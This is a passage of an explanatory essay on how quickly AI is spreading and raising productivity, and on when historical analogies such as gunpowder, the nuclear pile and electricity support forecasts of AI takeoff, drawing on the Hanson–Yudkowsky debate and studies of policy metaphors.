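| American firms that use AI | 22%, up from 18% in November 2025 | July 2026 |
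| American working hours in which people use generative AI | 5.7% | August 2025 |
| American working hours that generative AI saves | 1.6% | August 2025 |
| Coding activity among programmers with AI tools | Up by as much as 180% | Published September 2026 |
| Software releases | Up 30% | Published September 2026 |

Measured by number of users, AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did. About one person in seven uses ChatGPT every week, less than four years after its release. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming compared generative AI with earlier technologies at the same age. Their surveys found that 55 per cent of Americans used generative AI in August 2025. About 20 per cent used a personal computer three years after IBM launched its model, and about 30 per cent were online three years after the internet opened to commercial traffic.

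Narayanan and Kapoor object that this comparison overstates how fast AI has spread. A personal computer cost over $1,500 in 1981, and somebody who paid that much presumably meant to use it. A chatbot is free and runs on a device people already own, and anyone who asks it a single question counts as a user. Narayanan and Kapoor think people may even have adopted generative AI more slowly than the PC, depending on the measure. Comparing hours of use would be fairer than comparing numbers of users.

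The figures for firms come from a Census Bureau survey, as the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026. They start in November 2025 because the bureau had recently broadened its question, and the older wording gave much lower numbers. A rise from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months is fast but not unprecedented. If electricity's share of factory power followed a smooth S-shaped curve between 1899 and 1909, it took about sixteen months to make the same gain. By this rough comparison, AI is spreading through American businesses about twice as fast as electricity spread through American factories.

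The two measures differ, though, because a firm counts as using AI even if only one employee uses it occasionally, whereas a factory's electric share depended on how much of its machinery ran on motors. The survey also counts a corner shop and a large bank as one firm each, so it is a poor guide to how many people work with AI. Bick, Blandin and Deming found that about 37 per cent of workers used generative AI at work in August 2025. That is well above the share of firms that report using it, probably in part because large employers have adopted it more often and some managers don't know that their staff use it.

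More than half of Americans used generative AI in August 2025, but workers used it in fewer than 6 per cent of their working hours. It saved them time equal to 1.6 per cent of all working hours. If they spent that time as productively as the rest of their day, AI raised output per hour by a total of about 1.6 per cent over nearly three years. This estimate also depends on workers judging correctly how much time they saved. In METR's early-2025 study, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had made them 19 per cent slower.

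Output is further removed again. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent, but releases of software by only 30 per cent, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads didn't rise to match. A programmer who writes code 2.8 times as fast still has to decide what to build, test it, and get colleagues to approve it. If those other tasks took as long as before, a 30 per cent rise in releases is what we would expect if writing code had originally taken about 36 per cent of the time:

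$$\frac{1}{0.64 + 0.36/2.8} \approx 1.3$$

This is only an illustration, since 180 per cent is the top of the range and releases vary in size, but the bottleneck is the same kind that Thorstad describes in research. Even if programmers no longer spent any time writing code by hand, releases would rise by only about 56 per cent. A bigger increase would require faster testing and approval, or a different way of organising the work. The flat downloads point to another limit, the amount of time users have for new software.

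Reorganisation can also make productivity look worse than it is. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this the "productivity J-curve". Suppose a company with 100 workers assigns ten of them to redesign its procedures around AI. Statisticians count all 100 workers but don't count the new procedures as output, so measured productivity falls by about 10 per cent. It rises later, when the company benefits from procedures that never appeared in its accounts as an investment.

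Weak output figures in 2026 are therefore poor evidence that AI will have little effect. In 1919 more than half of American factory power was electric, yet output per hour had grown by only 12 per cent in the previous ten years. It grew by 72 per cent in the next ten. But the figures would also be weak at this stage for a technology that never changed productivity much. Better evidence would come from companies that have reorganised around AI, and particularly from new ones with no old methods to replace, since new factories were the first to get the full benefit of electricity.

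## When does a historical analogy support a forecast?

New factories benefited early from electricity because they had no old methods to replace, and new companies may benefit early from AI for the same reason. People who compare AI with past inventions often point to a resemblance without identifying a shared cause like this one, and a resemblance alone may not help predict what happens next.

### Likeness and cause

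An argument from analogy uses similarities between a familiar case, called the source, and a less familiar one, called the target, to infer that the target probably shares some further feature of the source. *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example from the philosopher Thomas Reid, who argued in 1785 that other planets might support life because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and spin on an axis, and several have moons.

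In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse set out such arguments in two columns, one for each case. Horizontal relations link similar features of the two cases, such as the Earth's moon and the moons of Mars. Vertical relations link features within a column, such as having a moon and supporting life. Hesse required the vertical relations to be causal. She also rejected any analogy whose target is already known to lack something essential to the cause. Reid's argument fails her test because he had a good list of similarities but gave no reason to think that moons or rotation make a planet habitable.

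Adding more similarities doesn't help if they are irrelevant to the outcome. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that being the same colour among swans is like being the same length among lines. In both cases, if the first matches the second and the second matches the third, the first matches the third. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but this similarity gives no reason to expect lines of the same length to do so.

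Burning gunpowder and AI research both speed themselves up, but this similarity isn't enough to support a forecast either. A forecaster also has to show that the speed-up in AI research outweighs the growing difficulty of the problems, just as exploding powder produces more heat than it loses.

Paul Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia article, thinks Hesse's causal requirement is on the right track but too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve ways in which lightning resembled the "electrical fluid" studied in laboratories, including its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metal. Pointed metal attracted the fluid, so he guessed that it would attract lightning too. He knew of no cause that connected these properties, yet experimenters in France proved him right in 1752.

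Bartha's test has two parts. The source must have a clear causal, statistical or logical connection between the shared features and the predicted one, and the target must have no known difference that would break this connection. *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme* objects that Bartha's criteria rely on vague words such as "essential" and "critical" and don't show how to combine them into a definite conclusion. Bartha (2020) accepts that no universal formula can separate good analogies from bad ones. A forecaster therefore has to know a lot about both gunpowder and AI research before comparing them.

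Franklin ended his list with "Let the experiment be made." His analogy gave him a reason to test the idea but didn't show that it was probably true. Kenny Easwaran, reviewing Bartha's book *By Parallel Reasoning*, notes that people typically use analogies in fields they don't yet understand well enough for stronger arguments. That is true of AI takeoff, and nobody can run a trial takeoff the way Franklin's followers could test his idea by putting up a metal rod. An analogy with no known cause behind it may still be a good reason to study fast takeoff or prepare for one, but nobody can use it to estimate how likely a fast takeoff is.

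Wolfgang Pietsch's *A causal approach to analogy* distinguishes predictive analogies from conceptual ones, which aren't meant to predict anything. Yudkowsky's analogy between AI and the first nuclear pile is mainly conceptual. It becomes predictive when he infers from the pile that almost critical AI will come only shortly before critical AI. The analogy supports that forecast only if the pile and AI have a cause in common.

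### Base rates without causes

Forecasters can also make a prediction without knowing the causes if they have enough past cases. In 2002 Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues reported that 58 railway projects had cost on average about 45 per cent more than planned. A city planning a new line can add 45 per cent to its budget without knowing why the others overran. The past projects are its reference class, the set of cases used to calculate the base rate for a forecast. The method works as long as there are many cases and the new one is similar to them.

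AI forecasters rarely have many historical cases to work from. In the AI Impacts survey, 12 of 38 technological trends had a large, robust jump. Those trends weren't a random sample, but even if they had been, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 19 to 47 per cent. With only two cases, the uncertainty is far greater. If just 22 per cent of economic transitions led to extremely fast growth, two in a row would still do so about one time in twenty.

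Narrowing a reference class makes the cases more alike but leaves fewer of them. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For jumps in AI, the narrowest class in the survey contains two trends, chess ratings and image recognition, and neither jumped. Two trends are too few for reliable statistics, so a forecaster has to go back to a broader class, and needs a view about causes to decide whether AI belongs with ships, explosives or whole economies.

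How the cases were chosen for the reference class also matters. Hanson's earlier growth modes are periods that began when growth sped up enormously, so every transition between them is fast by definition. They may indicate how fast growth would become if AI started another mode, but not how likely AI is to start one. To estimate that likelihood, he would also need to include inventions that looked promising but changed growth very little.

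Many arguments about AI don't meet the requirements of either method. Someone who cites the bomb, the aeroplane and Bitcoin, for example, has too few cases for a base rate and hasn't explained what made any of them sudden.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on method

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they shared. Yudkowsky's *The First World Takeover* (2008) begins with the origin of life. For about nine billion years, stars formed and burned out, but a star that burned for longer didn't pass on its advantage to other stars. Then a molecule began to copy itself, sometimes with errors, and the better copiers spread. Yudkowsky thought that an observer who had seen only stars would have found the idea of a squirrel insane, and could not have predicted this change by extrapolating any trend.

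Hanson replied the same day in *Abstraction, Not Analogy*. An abstraction ignores some details to focus on others, and which details matter depends on the question. We need to know a hammer's length and the weight of its head to work out how hard it hits, but its colour and texture to decide whether it would look good on a wall. A mask with the same colour and texture is a useful comparison for judging how the hammer would look, but not how hard it hits. Hanson thought growth economists already had suitable abstractions for AI, and that by those abstractions the arrival of humans, farming and industry was relevantly similar.

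The next day, *Whence Your Abstractions?* (Yudkowsky, 2008) distinguished two ways of predicting that hemlock will kill Socrates. One is to note that Socrates is human and that humans who drink hemlock die. The other is to examine his biochemistry and work out that the poison will stop his nerves from controlling his muscles, which someone could do without having seen hemlock kill anyone. Yudkowsky thought only the second method could work for something truly new. He also objected that grouping human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI under one word, "singularity", nearly assumed Hanson's conclusion.

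One reader thought the Socrates example unfair because it compares a child's reasoning with a graduate's. Another asked how much anyone knows about the underlying mechanics, and this is the weak point in Yudkowsky's case. Nobody had tested his account of self-improvement, whereas chemists have tested thousands of substances against their account of how poisons work.

Hanson made the same point in December, in *Test Near, Apply Far*. He wrote that it is "way too easy" to invent new theories, so people should first test them where evidence is plentiful. If a physicist proposed a new kind of matter to explain the vast voids in the distant universe, colleagues would want to know where to find or make some nearby. A theory that applies only to a distant and unprecedented event can't be tested this way. Hanson allowed such theories but thought people should have less confidence in them.

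Yudkowsky asked how well this rule would have worked for the arrival of human intelligence, using only abstractions that someone could have tested beforehand. Hanson conceded that some observers might not have had enough evidence to make a decent forecast. Yudkowsky also argued that old data can fit several theories that disagree about the future. For instance, the steady improvement of computer chips fits both a rule that progress depends on calendar time and a rule that it depends on how much thinking researchers do. The two rules have matched so far because human researchers think at a constant speed. If researchers ran on chips and thought a hundred times faster, the first rule would predict the same rate of progress as before, while the second might predict a rate a hundred times as fast.

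Hanson and Yudkowsky each made forecasts that illustrate the other's warning. Hanson's preferred growth curve fit the historical record very well but predicted far too much growth for 2020. Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI to make almost no progress below a threshold and to improve explosively above it, but the simplest economic model of research has no such sharp divide.

The best recent work combines the two approaches. Cunningham and colleagues study the feedback loop that worried Yudkowsky, but they describe it with a standard growth model and estimate its strength from records of AI progress. Estimating the loop's strength this way meets much of Hanson's demand for testing, but it can't fully answer Yudkowsky's objection, because the records come from a period when people did most of the research.

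Yudkowsky described two outcomes that would count against him. He wrote that it would be "a hit against me to some degree" if researchers pushed AI smoothly up to average human ability because it couldn't yet improve itself. AI progress has looked much like this so far. He would count it as a more serious failure if programmers pushed AI somewhat beyond the cleverest people and its intelligence still rose smoothly, with no explosion. AI hasn't yet overtaken people at AI research as a whole, so this prediction is still untested.

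### Can any invention be made to look smooth?

Readers had a similar argument in the comments on Korzekwa's post about major inventions. One commenter held that you can always find some measure on which an invention continues an earlier trend, so no evidence could disprove the claim that progress is continuous. For the atomic bomb, that measure was explosive energy per dollar. The commenter expected that if people survived a very sudden AI takeoff, a blogger would later plot each generation of AI as a modest improvement on the last and conclude that there had been no jump.

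Someone who tries enough measures of an invention's progress can probably find one that supports their view. Suppose an invention shows a jump on 80 per cent of possible measures. Someone who tries ten of them, with independent results, has an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one that looks smooth. The same problem arises for people looking for jumps. If only 10 per cent of measures show a jump, someone who tries twenty has an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one that does.

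Korzekwa replied that he was describing what usually happens, not a law. He counted nuclear weapons as an exception with an identifiable cause, and thought they should make people more worried about AI. He compared the Hiroshima bomb with the first laser. Both were fairly simple devices that used physics far superior to anything used before, but the laser was of little use at first. Lasers were cheap to build and rebuild, so the first one didn't need to be good. The bomb contained roughly a billion dollars' worth of enriched uranium, by his estimate, so its designers had to get it right before they built it.

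This comparison is more useful than the general pattern because it identifies a cause that forecasters can look for in AI. OpenAI seems to use most of its research computing for experiments, which suggests that AI developers can tolerate many failures. In this respect AI resembles the laser more than the bomb, though that could change if the decisive systems were too expensive to train more than once.

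The commenter preferred to ignore trends and study physical quantities. This can work well, as it did in nuclear physics. At the end of 1938, Meitner and Frisch calculated that the fragments of a split uranium nucleus would together weigh less than the original by about a fifth of the mass of a proton. By Einstein's equation E = mc², a kilogram of uranium could therefore release as much energy as nearly 20,000 tons of TNT. Nobody could have predicted that figure from a chart of earlier explosives. But physicists could do the calculation only after they knew that uranium split, and they couldn't use it to work out how long a bomb would take to build. For AI, the commenter suggested the Landauer limit, the least energy a computer can use to erase one bit of information. That limits how efficient ordinary computers can become, but not how soon they reach that efficiency or how intelligent a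 program can be.

To test the continuity claim fairly, forecasters would have to decide beforehand which measure to use, what shape of trend to assume and how large a deviation counts as a jump. The shape matters because an advance like the steamship *Great Eastern* can be a huge jump from one trend curve but a small one from another. Christiano's prediction about four-year and one-year doublings meets most of this standard, since he named the measure and the intervals in 2018.

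Someone could run a quicker test with the Epoch Capabilities Index, where the highest score reached 167 in September 2026 and has been rising by about 15 points a year. They could publish a straight line from 167 to 182 in September 2027, extend it to 2030, and agree in advance to count any model as a jump if it scores more than 15 points above the line on its release date. If no model did so by 2030, that would be real evidence that general ability advances continuously. It would be weak evidence about narrower abilities such as hacking, which would need their own lines.

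### How analogies mislead governments

Governments also reason from history, and political scientists have studied how this reasoning goes wrong. In *Analogies at War*, Yuen Foong Khong (1992) used interviews with senior officials and declassified documents to study the American decisions of 1965 to fight in Vietnam. He argues that officials used analogies to work out what was happening and what to do, as well as to justify their decisions. The Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France gave in to Hitler, suggested that the stakes were high. The Korean War suggested that intervention could succeed, but that too violent an attack might bring China into the war. The French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954 suggested that the United States would lose.

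Korea was a poor guide because South Vietnam lacked some of the conditions that had made intervention work in Korea. George Ball, a senior State Department official, pointed out in 1964 that South Korea had a stable government and faced an open invasion, whereas South Vietnam had a weak government and was fighting guerrillas within its own borders. President Johnson's advisers heard this argument and mostly kept using the analogy. Khong draws on psychology to explain such mistakes. People tend to choose past cases for their superficial similarities, then keep relying on them despite contrary evidence.

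The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1976 that politicians are especially drawn to events they experienced themselves. AI forecasters may have a similar bias towards the history they know best, which is probably electrification for an economist and the Manhattan Project for a physicist. The Rockefeller Foundation has applied the dispute over Munich and Korea to AI, and says that metaphors "tame" what is new by making it seem familiar.

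Matthijs Maas (2023), in *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, collected 55 analogies for AI and considered what each suggests to policymakers. Comparing AI with nuclear weapons draws attention to races between states and the spread of dangerous technology, while comparing it with electricity draws attention to its wide usefulness and its effects on jobs and inequality. A government that accepted the first comparison would probably plan for a crisis within years, and one that accepted the second might plan for decades of retraining, even if neither had examined any evidence about how fast AI would develop.

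Metaphors don't always have such a large effect. Maas describes a 2011 experiment in which most people wanted tougher policing whether they had read about crime as a "beast" or as a "virus". The majority was smaller in the "virus" group, which put more weight on policies that resembled public health. The effects can be greater when a metaphor becomes part of an institution. For over a decade the American military described the internet as "cyberspace", another domain of war like land or sea, and Maas says this supported the creation of US Cyber Command. He warns that a favoured analogy can hide the alternatives, miss an important feature of a technology or suggest one that it doesn't have.

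In their 1986 book *Thinking in Time*, Richard Neustadt and Ernest May advise officials to list what is known, unclear and presumed about their own situation before using an analogy. Officials should then write down how the situation resembles the past case and how it differs. Neustadt and May also recommend asking what new evidence would change one's mind, a question they took from the swine flu scare of 1976. After a soldier died in New Jersey, officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic and decided to vaccinate the whole country. Russell Alexander, a public health professor advising them, asked what new evidence would change their minds, and they had no good answer. The pandemic never came, and the government stopped the programme amid reports of a paralysing illness, after vaccinating more than 40 million people.

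### A causal test for five analogies

The table applies the causal test, together with Alexander's question, to the main comparisons between AI and earlier changes.

| Analogy | What made it fast or slow | Does AI have that cause? | What observation would show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burning powder | Fast, because heat speeds up the reaction more than it speeds up cooling | Partly. AI speeds up research, but nobody knows how steeply this effect rises | Each new model speeds up research by more than the last one did, with the same staff and chips |
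| The nuclear pile | Fast once each fission caused more than one other, though delayed neutrons slowed it near the threshold | Probably not yet. On most estimates for 2026, one doubling of software efficiency leads to less than one more | Software efficiency doubles in less and less time while staff and chips stay fixed |
| The atomic bomb | Sudden, because nuclear energy was vastly denser than chemical energy, weak bombs made little sense, and the work was secret | Mostly not. Weak models sell, and no comparable new source of ability is known, but companies can keep strong models private | A new training method adds several years' normal progress on existing chips, or private models get years ahead of public ones |
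| The Industrial Revolution | Slow at first, because the new industries were small, engines improved slowly, and machines and railways took capital to build | Partly. AI improves much faster than steam engines did, but chip factories and power stations still take years | Productivity growth spreads from software to construction, energy and manufacturing |
| Electricity | Slow, because old factories still worked and owners had to rebuild them and reorganise the work | Partly. Most users have nothing to build, but they still have to change procedures and decide who is responsible for mistakes | New companies organised around AI produce far more per worker than older rivals with the same models |

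The analogies are not independent evidence for fast or slow change. Gunpowder and the nuclear pile illustrate nearly the same mechanism, a reaction that grows because it produces heat or neutrons faster than it loses them, so the two together are barely more informative than either alone. The pile suggests fast change and electricity suggests slow change, but both can be good guides because the pile applies to research inside AI companies and electricity to their customers.

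Economists could make the observations for the Industrial Revolution and electricity from business records and national statistics, although the national statistics may take years to show a clear result. The observations for the other three analogies depend on figures that AI companies mostly keep private, though the companies could share these figures with outside auditors without publishing their methods.
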